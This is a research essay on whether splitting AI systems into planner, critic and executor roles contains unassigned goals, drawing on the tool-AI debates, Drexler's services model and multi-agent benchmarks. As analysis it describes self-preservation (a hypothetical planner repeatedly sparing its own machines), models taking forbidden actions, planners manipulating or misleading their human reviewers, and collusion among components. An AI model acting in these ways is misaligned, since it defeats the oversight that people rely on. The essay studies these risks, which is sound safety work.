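# Does separating planners from executors contain goal-directed behavior in systems of trained models?

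## What is being separated, and what the separation is meant to prevent

Role separation is the practice of giving planning, reviewing and acting to different components of an AI system. Engineers mostly adopt it because an expensive model can write a plan once while cheaper components carry it out, and because a long job fits more easily into several short working memories than into one. Separation might also make a system safer. If one component only plans, another only reviews and a third only acts, perhaps no component can both settle on an aim of its own and pursue it. An older proposal, tool AI, similarly limits systems to offering information or plans and leaves decisions and actions to people. It is much less clear whether separation prevents components from pursuing their own aims when every component is a trained model.

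A trained model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs score well, so nobody writes the behavior by hand. The models discussed here are mostly language models, which take in text and produce text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes such a model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components. It defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt over many steps and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. Because a language model only produces text, it needs ordinary software, called a scaffold, to turn that text into actions. The scaffold passes messages between models, gives them tools and runs a loop in which the model writes a request, the scaffold runs the command,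 the result comes back as more text, and the model writes its next request.

### Three common designs

In a planner/executor design, the planner chooses a course of action and writes it down, and the executor turns the plan into commands, messages or purchases. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a version in which the planner finishes the whole plan, often as a machine-readable list, before the system touches any outside data. The executor then receives one step at a time. It may be a few lines of fixed code that map each step to a function, a small model, or a full agent. These differ greatly in how much discretion they have, since fixed code has none and an agent has to work out for itself how to complete each step.

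A proposer/critic design adds a component that scores, approves or rejects what another component proposes. Del Rosario and colleagues call this component a verifier and say it can be a person, a set of rules or another language model. They advise that an automated verifier use a different prompt, persona or model from the planner, so it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. They present these as alternatives, though changing the persona is a much smaller change than changing the model.

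The orchestrator/subagent design has become common in coding products. An orchestrator is a model that divides a task, assigns the pieces to other models, called subagents, and combines the results. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for its coding tool Claude Code, describes subagents that each work in their own context window (the text a model can see) and return only a summary. Orchestrators and subagents usually communicate in plain language. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal assistants, the orchestrator describes the task in a prompt, and the subagent interprets it according to its own instructions. Real systems mix designs freely. For example, one of Claude Code's built-in subagents only does research for a plan.

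### A test for goal-directed behavior

Goal-directed behavior keeps producing the same outcome by changing its means when circumstances change. One can test for it by blocking a system's usual route to an outcome and seeing whether the system finds another. In *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook he finished in 1890, the psychologist William James (1918) compared iron filings with Romeo. If a card separates the filings from a magnet, they press against the card forever, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. Similarly, a frog trapped under an inverted jar of water swims down and around the rim to reach the air, while a bubble would stay lodged at the top.

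James took the choice of means for an end as the mark of mind, which was contentious among physiologists of his time. A headless frog with acid on its right knee wipes it off with its right foot, and if that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left. Some of James's contemporaries inferred from this that the spinal cord acts with purpose. For AI systems, the question of mind can stay open, because a system that finds its way around obstacles is hard to stop whether or not it has a mind.

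A negative result on this test is ambiguous, because a system that stays stuck at the wall may have no goal beyond it or may simply be bad at climbing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem and a worse one, that a system with a misaligned goal could behave well for as long as doing so was useful to it. The first problem is why formal measures, such as the one in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), compare what a model does with what it is able to do.

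A goal can come from a user, who writes it into the model's instructions, or from training, which can leave a tendency in the weights to bring about some outcome that nobody asked for in the task at hand. Arghal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small experiment in which they told a language model to reach a goal square on a grid. When a locked door stood in the way, the model fetched the key in every run, as the assigned goal required. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took the model off the best path, 75% went toward the key. The researchers conjecture that associations from training explain this. The result is weak evidence of a second goal, because nobody blocked the route to the key to see whether the model would find another. The model may have been drawn to the key without pursuing it as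 a goal. But the tendency came from somewhere other than the instructions, and a model carries any tendency in its weights into every role it plays.

Overstepping a limit is a separate kind of failure. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models legitimate tasks in simulated workplaces. When the limits on the task were no longer in the model's context and a forbidden action was available, the models took such an action in 55% of runs. When the researchers restored the limits, the rate fell to zero. The task was the same in both cases, and the models needed no new goal to do damage while pursuing it.

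### Five things that "splitting" can mean

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes any agent by its instruction, context, tools and underlying model. Two components can differ in one of these and match in the rest, so "we split the system in two" may describe quite different arrangements. Components can also differ in the reward that shaped their models in training, which the list omits because it belongs to a model's history.

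The simplest way to separate a planner from its executors is to give them different prompts. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), for instance, the planner and its workers are one model under different role instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes most current multi-agent systems as homogeneous, meaning all roles share one base model and differ only in prompts, tools and position in the workflow. It argues that such a system is equivalent to a single model switching roles. At each step the workflow selects a role with prompt p, and the base model b writes a message m with probability b(m | p, h), where h is the history so far. A single model that receives the same p and h draws from the same distribution. If that holds at every step, the whole transcript has the same distribution too. The proof assumes that tools return the same results for the same inputs,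 that the choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and tool outputs, and that the sampling of words is deterministic or uses shared randomness.

Two roles played by one model therefore differ only in their prompts unless the designer adds another difference. The proof assumes that every role has the same history h, so the designer could give the roles different histories. If the critic cannot read what the planner wrote while forming its plan, the two condition on different histories and differ in more than their prompts.

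Separate weights are a larger change, and a developer usually has to request them. According to Anthropic, a custom subagent in Claude Code runs by default on the model of the conversation that started it. The degree of difference also varies, since two models may be slightly altered copies of the same original. Separate weights allow a developer to train one role without changing the other. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026), which measured competence rather than containment, compared training only the planner with training both roles in shared weights. On its Amazon tasks, planner-only training reached 68.3% success and joint training reached 48.8%, although joint training did better on one of the four task sets.

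Separating information means deciding what each component can see. A subagent in the system of Ruan and colleagues works only from the instruction and context that the orchestrator chose for it. A component that knows nothing of the wider situation has less information to use in pursuing any aim of its own, but it may also not know what limits apply to it. For example, Claude Code's built-in Explore and Plan subagents start without the user's files of standing instructions, to save time and money, so they don't initially see a rule that exists only in those files.

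Permissions determine what a component can do, and the scaffold enforces them. A scaffold that offers no delete command doesn't rely on the model to obey a prompt against deleting files. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the planner no tools if it can manage without them, and giving the executor only the tool for its current step. For example, the executor would have a calculator while it computes a total, and would get access to email only when the step is to send the result. Ruan and colleagues limit their orchestrator to two actions, delegating and finishing. Defaults tend to be more permissive. Under the orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, subagents inherit the parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them.

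The last split is in the training reward, the score that reinforcement learning uses to adjust a model's weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes a system called OPERA that rewards each role separately: the planning model for a valid breakdown of the question, the answering model for sound reasoning and correct facts, and the query-rewriting model for relevance and format. Other systems in the survey use a shared outcome reward, a single score based on the final result that updates every module. Models can share a reward and still have separate weights, as in *Dr. MAS* (2026), which trains several models on one signal of success or failure. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) combines both kinds of reward. It pairs a model that writes code with one that writes tests, and adds role-specific rewards to a team reward for the share of reference tests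 the program passes.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

Containment here means keeping a system from pursuing outcomes beyond its assigned task. The strong claim for role separation is that neither the divided system nor any of its parts pursues unassigned goals. The weak claim is that separation makes such pursuit rarer, weaker or easier to notice.

The strong and weak claims need different evidence. One well-documented counterexample would refute the strong claim, and testing the parts separately can't establish it, because it also covers what they do together. Testing the weak claim requires a comparison with an undivided system that has the same models, tools and task. The comparison must also account for competence. A divided system that fails at half its assigned work will presumably fail at unassigned projects too, and it would be odd to credit the division with containing them.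 The three parts of the weak claim can also hold independently of one another. For example, a written plan might make an unwanted aim easier to spot without making it less frequent.

### An example: cutting a cloud bill

Suppose a company pays $100,000 a month for rented machines and storage, and tells a divided system to cut the bill by 30%. Four components do the work, while the scaffold carries messages between them, holds the passwords and keeps a log.

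| Component | What it sees | What it may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator | The company's request and the reports that come back | Assign pieces of the job; declare it finished |
| Planner | The itemized bill, a list of machines and how busy each one is | Write a plan |
| Critic | The request, the plan and the company's written rules | Approve, reject or comment |
| Executor, as a subagent | One approved step and the results of its own commands | Resize, stop or delete the machines and storage named in that step |

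In the cheapest version, all four are the same model, so the company has separated their prompts, information and permissions but not their weights or rewards. It could buy the critic from another developer, which would separate the critic's weights from the others'. If it trained the planner and executor on past jobs and scored both by the final bill, the two would share an outcome reward.

If the cloud provider refuses to shrink the largest database, the executor reports the failure, and the planner turns to cutting idle machines and old backups until the bill falls to $70,000. This is goal-directed behavior, and it is what the company is paying for. But if the deleted backups include records that the company must keep by law, the system has overstepped a limit while still pursuing its assigned goal.

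Suppose instead that the plans keep sparing one group of machines, the ones the system itself runs on. The first plan lists them as essential. The company strikes that out, and the next plan moves them to another department's account. The company forbids the transfer, and the third plan replaces them with smaller machines under a new name. Each plan finds another way to protect the machines the system runs on, though nobody asked for that. Even this would not quite settle the matter, because the system has to keep running to finish the job, so protecting the machines might serve the assigned goal. The evidence would be stronger if the plans kept protecting them after the savings were in place, or when doing so meant missing the target.

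The strong claim is that nothing like this happens in the divided system. The weak claim is that it happens less often than with a single model holding all the passwords, or goes less far, or the company catches it sooner because the plan must be written down before anything runs. How soon the company catches it may depend on the critic, which cannot see the machines and has only the planner's statement that the group is essential.

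## From tool AI to divided systems

The idea of separating planning from action is older than language models. In 2012 the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was warning about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The institute expected an AGI to reshape the world to maximize a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and wanted to find a function that would be safe to maximize. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a review for the charity evaluator GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected the simpler option of building AI that only gives advice.

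### Tool AI

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, take another road or stay at home. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with the same first step:

1. Calculate which action A would maximize a parameter P, given a data set D.
2. A tool then summarizes the calculation for the user, including A's likely effects and the other actions that scored well. An agent executes A.

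If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write a step 2 that reports instead of executing. Neither step instructs the tool to bring about a high value of P, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a deceptive report. He distinguished this from locking a dangerous agent in a box and asking it questions, because a tool would have no aims for the box to block.

The argument requires step 1 to be a distinct step that programmers can isolate. Karnofsky thought this was true of most or all modern software, and he suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence itself involves listing and scoring actions before taking any. He acknowledged that some routes to AGI, such as a black-box copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode. Trained language models fit the argument awkwardly because nobody writes step 1 for them, and any such calculation happens in the weights, alongside any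 other tendencies that training left there. The developer can still separate calculation from action outside the model, by choosing whether the scaffold displays the output or runs it, but nothing guarantees that separation inside the model.

Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool would have to act in order to gather data. He said it could treat its data D as fixed and recommend collecting more, or use a small set of approved actions such as search queries. Others objected that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to install a safe utility function. That is an argument against the institute's research program, but it gives no reason to think that tools would win the race.

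Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that both steps hid most of the difficulty. Karnofsky had sketched step 1 as a loop over all possible actions. A real planner can examine only a tiny fraction of them, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as how it scores them. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can check a solution, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by inventing new algorithms, so a planner that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code, which would make it much less like a route finder.

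Yudkowsky thought reporting was no easier. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. The designer might ask for plans that people can understand, but then the program is choosing among explanations by their effect on the reader. He borrowed an example from an online commenter in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program only reports that death is near and unavoidable, but the patient then commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

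Yudkowsky thought planning tools might turn out to be the right approach, but he also thought building them safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, because the two would be so similar inside.

### Services, and then open agencies

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. A service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document. Translation may draw on enormous knowledge of history, chemistry or human psychology, but the task is only to turn one text into another. Such a system could produce agents without relying on them to drive its progress.

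Drexler argued that automating AI research would make AI technology improve faster and faster without any one system improving itself. Many people had instead expected superintelligence to come from an agent that rewrites itself. He reasoned that AI research is made up of tasks, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can automate these too. Developing new services then becomes another service, in which stable systems build other stable systems and people can test each one before using it.

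The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible one. Drexler pointed out that, by the same thesis, its only goal might be a small task with a fixed end. Such a machine would have no need to preserve itself or acquire resources for the indefinite future.

Drexler also addressed the worry about persuasive advice. If a planner chooses the message that leads to the best expected outcome, a message that manipulates the reader into a good outcome scores well. If the planner instead estimates the expected outcome of each action the reader could take, manipulation doesn't improve the score. The patient in Yudkowsky's example would get a list of treatments with their costs and risks. Drexler conceded that competition might still favor systems whose messages are perversely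 appealing. Training a model on users' approval would push it in that direction.

The services model assumes that optimizing a system for a bounded task keeps its behavior within that task, and that a collection of bounded services will not start to behave like an agent. Drexler argued at length for the first assumption, on the ground that optimizing for speed and quality leaves no room for computation that does not serve the task. He was more cautious about the second, writing that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behavior needed further study and that his model would mitigate the control problem without solving it.

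Developers have since turned to general models that they prompt into one role after another. A separately trained translation system fits Drexler's description of a service, but these models do not. Even when the prompt sets a narrow task, the model's training was broad, so any narrowness has to come from the instructions, information and permissions it is given.

Drexler took account of this in 2023 with his open agency model. Generative models propose several plans, other models criticize them, and people choose one. Executors then carry out the chosen plan in bounded tasks with budgets and deadlines, and people revise it as results come in. He meant this for large undertakings such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepted that a single agent could play chess or drive a car. He also stressed that the open agency model describes roles rather than the systems that fill them,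 so a developer could give any or all roles to an arbitrarily capable AI model.

One reader of the proposal objected that the people choosing among plans contribute very little. Choosing one plan out of N conveys at most log₂ N bits of information. That is 3.3 bits for ten plans and only 32 bits, or 4 bytes, for four billion, while a serious plan runs to thousands of bytes, so nearly all of the content comes from the planner. The reader suggested having people compare two drafts at a time, with the planner revising between comparisons. Each comparison conveys one bit, so four billion drafts would yield two billion bits. The calculation is sound, but it measures how finely people can specify a plan, not how much their choice matters, since a one-bit veto can prevent a disaster.

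Later that year Drexler extended the idea to what he called role architectures, relying more on the nature of language models. Training on text rewards a model for predicting the next word, not for changing anything in the world, so he took these models to show that high intelligence can exist without goals of its own. He admitted that they readily play characters who have goals, including machines that seek power, because their training text is full of such stories. His safeguards were to give the model short tasks, with little or no memory carried between them, and to carry out plans in small steps, so that an occasional serious mistake would be tolerable from a model that usually does roughly what people intend.

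The claim about training is less reliable now than the safeguards are. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to reward models for finishing tasks, as with the planners and executors trained on a shared outcome reward, so one can no longer infer from the training method that a model doesn't tend to bring about particular outcomes. Keeping tasks short and stakes small doesn't rely on that inference, but it does require designers to be willing to do so, which depends partly on what they give up.

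### Planning ability without goals

All these proposals assume that a component can plan well without having goals. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas defend this assumption by dividing agency into goals, the capacity to act, awareness of one's situation, and planning capacity. For example, someone who wants tea has hands and legs, knows where the kettle is, and works out that the next step is to go downstairs and put it on.

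In a person, goals, knowledge of the situation, planning and action all come together, but Cotton-Barratt and Douglas found many arrangements that divide them. A management consultant plans for a client, who supplies the goal and acts on the plan. The executor of a will knows the situation, plans and acts, but pursues a dead person's wishes. A company's board makes decisions for a legal entity that has a goal on paper but no mind. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas define planning capacity as a function that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a description of an action that would be somewhat effective in pursuing that goal. Because the goal is an input, the same function can plan for different goals.

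People can already plan for goals they don't hold, to some extent. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to burgle anything. But the homeowner does this planning because of another goal, which is to keep the burglar out. Consultants also have aims of their own, which is why clients worry about conflicts of interest.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas claimed only that the components are potentially separable. They acknowledged that developers might struggle to build strong, general planning ability without accidentally including something goal-directed, and that people might suspect a developer of doing so deliberately. They also distinguished an ulterior motive from a mere bias. A friend who never suggests breaking the law gives biased advice, but that bias is unlikely to turn into an attempt to gain power. Blocking a planner's first route would distinguish the two,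 because a planner with its own goal would look for another route, whereas a biased planner only leaves options out.

### Soares's objection

In a 2022 review of other researchers' proposals, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paraphrased Drexler as saying that splitting AI into services makes it safe because no single piece is capable enough to be dangerous. Soares warned that this paraphrase might be unfair. He expected that such a split would either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", making the pieces irrelevant, or leave one piece with enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem, which is the problem of getting a capable system to aim at what its makers intend.

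"Irrelevant" here meant that limited services could not help people prevent anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Soares did not doubt that a translation service is useful, but he thought undivided systems would improve so quickly that they would end the world before people with divided ones could prevent it.

Drexler replied that he had never assumed limited intelligence. He accepted very capable components and based his case on how they relate to one another, particularly his claim that collusion among them is easy to disrupt. The designer of a related architecture said the dangerous capability would be in the component that invents engineering solutions. The plan was to give that component a formal specification and check its designs against it mathematically. This designer also accepted that the architecture sidesteps the central problem, if that problem is to build a system humanity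 could defer to forever, and defended it as a compromise for when time is short.

So the defenders mostly concede the second half of the dilemma, and current practice is consistent with this, since the planner is usually a general model that could fill any other role. This damages the strong claim, because if the planner can be arbitrarily capable, the fact that it only plans is no evidence about what it is trying to achieve, and somebody still has to find that out. The dilemma does less damage to the weak claim. A capable planner with an aim nobody assigned could still do less harm than the same model acting freely, if it has no tools and others must approve its plan. Soares did not argue otherwise. He objected that this would leave the hard problem unsolved and that other people would not wait.

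### Do agents outcompete tools?

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, made the fullest argument that people would not wait. Part of the argument is economic, since customers want results rather than advice, and requiring people to approve each action slows everything down. Gwern applied Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up computer programs, to this delay. If people account for a fraction h of the time a process takes, making everything else instantaneous speeds it up by a factor of at most 1/h. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed.

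How much this matters depends on the work. If a construction project takes 200 days and people spend two of them choosing among plans, removing the people saves 1% of the time. Drexler could cite such a case to support his view that competition gives little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. But if AI shortens the other 198 days to two, the human choice takes half the total time, and removing it doubles the speed. As the rest of an open agency gets faster, human choice takes up a larger share of the time.

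People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, the humans once chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions. By Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games from about 2007, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses what data to look at, how long to compute and which experiments to run learns more from the same resources. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached professional strength at Go by predicting the moves in human games, and it became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern added a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because an agent can always choose to only report. He granted that agents are harder to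 build and can need much more computation to train.

Gwern has so far been closer to right than Karnofsky about the demand for AI that acts. Karnofsky expected tools to be the default, but the coding products described earlier run commands in a loop. Those products also use orchestrators and subagents, which is consistent with Gwern's argument. A planner with executors attached is an agent in his sense, because the system acts without a person carrying out each step. His argument therefore applies much more to the human choice in Drexler's model than to the division of roles among machines.

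For ideal systems, one might extend the proof by arguing that a single agent can play every role in turn, so the best undivided system performs at least as well as the best divided one. Real models have limited context windows and get distracted, so whether dividing them reduces performance has to be measured.

### When division costs performance and when it pays

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four divided designs on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same so that a divided system couldn't win just by using more computation. In one of the four designs, an orchestrator and subagents work together over several rounds. This design's average success rates were as follows.

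| Tasks | Single agent | Orchestrator and subagents | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 63% | 62% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | −50.3% |

The average change across all tasks and all four divided designs was −0.3%, but that average includes both a large gain and a large loss. The small differences in software and command-line work are weak evidence because each configuration attempted only 20 of those tasks.

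The researchers read records of runs to explain the extremes. A financial question often breaks into independent parts. One subagent read regulatory news, another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, while a single agent had worked through its sources one after another and not very deeply. By contrast, a single agent crafted a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the wall. The divided system assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate subagents. Only the crafting subagent was necessary, and the messages among them used up budget that the work needed.

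The two tasks differed in how they were divided as well as in their results. The financial task was split by subject, and each subagent did a whole small job. The crafting task was split by function, with gathering information separated from acting, which is much closer to role separation. This is one traced example in a game, so it hardly proves that separating planning from action adds substantial overhead. But it shows that the overhead would come from having to pass information between agents when each step depends on what the last one revealed.

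Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. This is only a tendency in their data. Letting agents talk directly to one another improved performance by 5.6% on office work, where a single agent already succeeded on 63% of tasks, while the orchestrator made performance worse on the command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded on 34%. On held-out data, the statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best design in 87% of cases. If the tendency holds, dividing any given task among agents will become less worthwhile as models improve, and people will divide harder tasks instead.

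The researchers also found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and the system only joined their outputs, compared with 4.4-fold when an orchestrator could check the work. These factors estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. Divided systems failed at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, and error growth did not significantly predict performance once the researchers had controlled for other aspects of coordination. An orchestrator that checks results seems to help, but by much less than the 17.2 and 4.4 figures suggest.

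Companies can usually spend more on a divided system, which changes the comparison. Anthropic's 2025 research product used Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that it beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in the company's internal tests. Such systems also used about 15 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, as an ordinary chat, and The Decoder reported that token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens, since parallel subagents each have a context window to fill. The software developer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic as saying that the system did especially well on questions with several independent directions to pursue, which agrees with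 the results on the financial tasks.

A newer experiment shows how much a comparison between agent systems depends on what one holds fixed. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm therefore found about 13 times as many flaws in total, but only about three times as many per million tokens (roughly 10 against 3).

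However, about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories, where the researchers had confined the independent agents. In the core code alone, the swarm found about 5 per million, and Anthropic judged the two methods comparable there. Only 12 flaws appeared in both methods' results, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite spending four times as much.

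The swarm's lead thus came largely from its agents' freedom to decide where to look. They also built their own tools and specialized in kinds of flaw without being told to. This fits Gwern's argument that choosing one's own data is an advantage. It poses a problem for Drexler's argument, because a bounded task removes that choice, and an agent that keeps to its assigned directory can't find flaws in others. Both sides of this comparison used many agents, so it measures the value of coordination and discretion, not the value of dividing the work.

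The agents did much worse when they depended on one another's work. Anthropic had swarms spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged a falling share of their proposed changes into the common code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the newest model, Sonnet 5, both shared files and merged its changes. This suggests that some of the problems with dividing work will shrink as models improve. Research summarized in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise found that gains can level off or reverse as teams grow, and attributed this to redundant output, too little diversity and coordination overhead.

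The researchers also tried assigning roles, such as programming and play-testing, and in other runs made one agent the chief executive. Neither improved the games much. Because all the games were bad, the experiment can't show whether roles would help on a task the models could do, but it doesn't support the idea that naming roles in a prompt is enough to organize the work.

Division helps when the parts are independent, a single agent struggles and there is money for more tokens. It hurts most when each step depends on the last. Competition will often favor some kind of division, but not necessarily the kind Karnofsky and Drexler wanted for safety. None of these comparisons measured how much is lost when the planner has no tools or a person chooses among plans. A company cutting its cloud bill might well send ten subagents to look for savings in ten departments, because that is faster. If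 each subagent can both decide what to delete and delete it, the company has replaced one large agent with ten small ones without separating planning from execution.

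## The planner: how a goal can be built into a plan

Suppose a designer separates planning from execution and gives the planner no tools. The planner can't delete a file or send a message, but it still determines what the executors will try to do. Whether a goal that no one assigned can enter the system this way depends on how the planner chooses among plans.

### How a planner chooses

A planner generates candidate plans, predicts the results of each, scores those results, and selects a plan by its score. A chess program that searches ahead does each step explicitly. It lists the legal moves, works out the positions they could lead to, scores those positions, and plays the move with the best score.

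*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this explicit planning with the implicit planning of a neural network that proposes a good chess move at once. Nobody can identify when such a network compared the alternatives. Much of the comparing happened during training, which strengthened whatever tended to win.

A language model used as a planner may write out several options and compare them, but its weights influence which options it considers and which one it chooses, so a tendency left by training could act at any step. The model might omit the option of switching off a certain machine, overestimate the disruption this would cause, or score the result too low. The written plan would be the same in all three cases, so reading it wouldn't reveal which had happened.

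### Three selection rules

Let p be a plan and V a score for outcomes, such as the money saved. E stands for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen. A planner could select plans by any of these rules:

1. The outcome rule selects the plan with the best predicted outcome once people have seen it and an executor has carried it out. It maximizes E[V | p is shown and executed].
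2. The approval rule selects the plan that people, or a critic, are most likely to approve. It maximizes Pr(approval | p is shown).
3. The fixed-predictor rule uses a predictor M that the developer trained beforehand and no longer changes. It maximizes M's estimate of E[V | p is executed, and showing p affects nobody].

The outcome rule rewards anything that raises V, including, as Drexler warned, the effect of the plan's wording on its readers. If a frightening paragraph makes managers cut spending, the savings count toward V. The approval rule rewards whatever gets the plan approved. Making the plan better helps, but so does leaving out the part that would worry people, and nothing that happens after approval affects the score.

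Under the fixed-predictor rule, neither the frightening paragraph nor the omission helps a plan win, but a step that deceives a supplier still can, because the deception is part of carrying out the plan. A plan can also win because the predictor, M, overrates it. Bengio and colleagues call such plans "false treasures" that exist only in the model. The more candidates a planner searches, the more false treasures it will find. The same problem arises when a planner optimizes against a trained critic.

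The fixed-predictor rule is hard to maintain. Whenever people reject a manipulative plan and retrain the planner to avoid similar ones, they are selecting the planner partly by their own reactions, and the rule drifts toward selecting for approval. Training that rewards approval of single steps changes the details of this problem but still relies on people's reactions.

### Plans that people only read

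In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued about such planners with another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, in an online chat that Soares moderated. The exchange contains no experiments and concerns systems far more capable than those that existed then.

Ngo asked about a system that plans much better than any human but only writes its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select the plans. He saw no obvious difference in safety between a system that designs nanomachines and sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory, and one that gives the sequences to a person who reads them and retypes them into an email.

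Ngo compared the planner to the visual cortex, which recognizes objects without choosing what to see based on the consequences. He asked why a planner couldn't also produce its output without choosing it for its consequences. He guessed that people would train the planner by giving feedback on its plans, so it might learn the approval rule, which is to write plans that get good feedback instead of plans that are good.

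Yudkowsky agreed that a planner selecting for approval is still selecting for something that happens in the world. But he thought the problem would remain even if the designers avoided this and got exactly the plans they asked for. A good plan is a path from the present situation to a particular result, so he thought the danger lay in finding such paths, whatever kind of system finds them.

Ngo then proposed a planner that takes a situation and a goal as inputs, much like Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's planning function. He suggested giving it an imaginary situation, so that it would reason about how to achieve a goal without trying to achieve one. Yudkowsky agreed that this made sense and that the planner would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". But he doubted that training on imaginary situations would reliably produce a system that cared only about imaginary situations.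 A plan that would kill its readers in the imagined world might also kill them in this one. Anyone could also present the real world to the planner as a hypothetical, which would make it dangerous even if the planner itself hadn't changed.

Soares pointed out that one difference remained, since the planner only describes actions while an agent performs them. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the agent.

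In a planner/executor system, the developer has already written that line. The planner's input is a real situation, and the scaffold passes the planner's plan to an executor. The separation still provides safeguards such as a written record and limits on the executor, but these support only the weak claim.

Ngo also asked whether training could lead a moderately superhuman planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines while spending 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. He said that to be safe, it would have to spend so little time on the idea that it never finished the thought.

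When Ngo suggested limiting the planner to short, high-level descriptions, Yudkowsky replied that the danger depends on how hard the plan was to find. He said he could easily write a safe program that prints an instruction to save the world, but it would be useless.

Much of the disagreement is about how closely a planner's abilities are linked. Yudkowsky compared a planner that is good at engineering but unable to manipulate people to a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. He thought such a planner could be built in principle, but that ordinary training in engineering would also produce the ability to manipulate. This is a reason to expect that a strong planner could manipulate the people who read its plans, but less reason to expect that it would, since that depends on what it selects plans for. Ngo thought training could strongly influence what a planner selects for, at least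 for systems not too far above human level.

### The search for powerful plans

In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictionalized dialogue with the researcher John Wentworth, Raymond Arnold tries to work out what Yudkowsky meant. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost everything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan that ignores them is much easier to specify than one that respects them.

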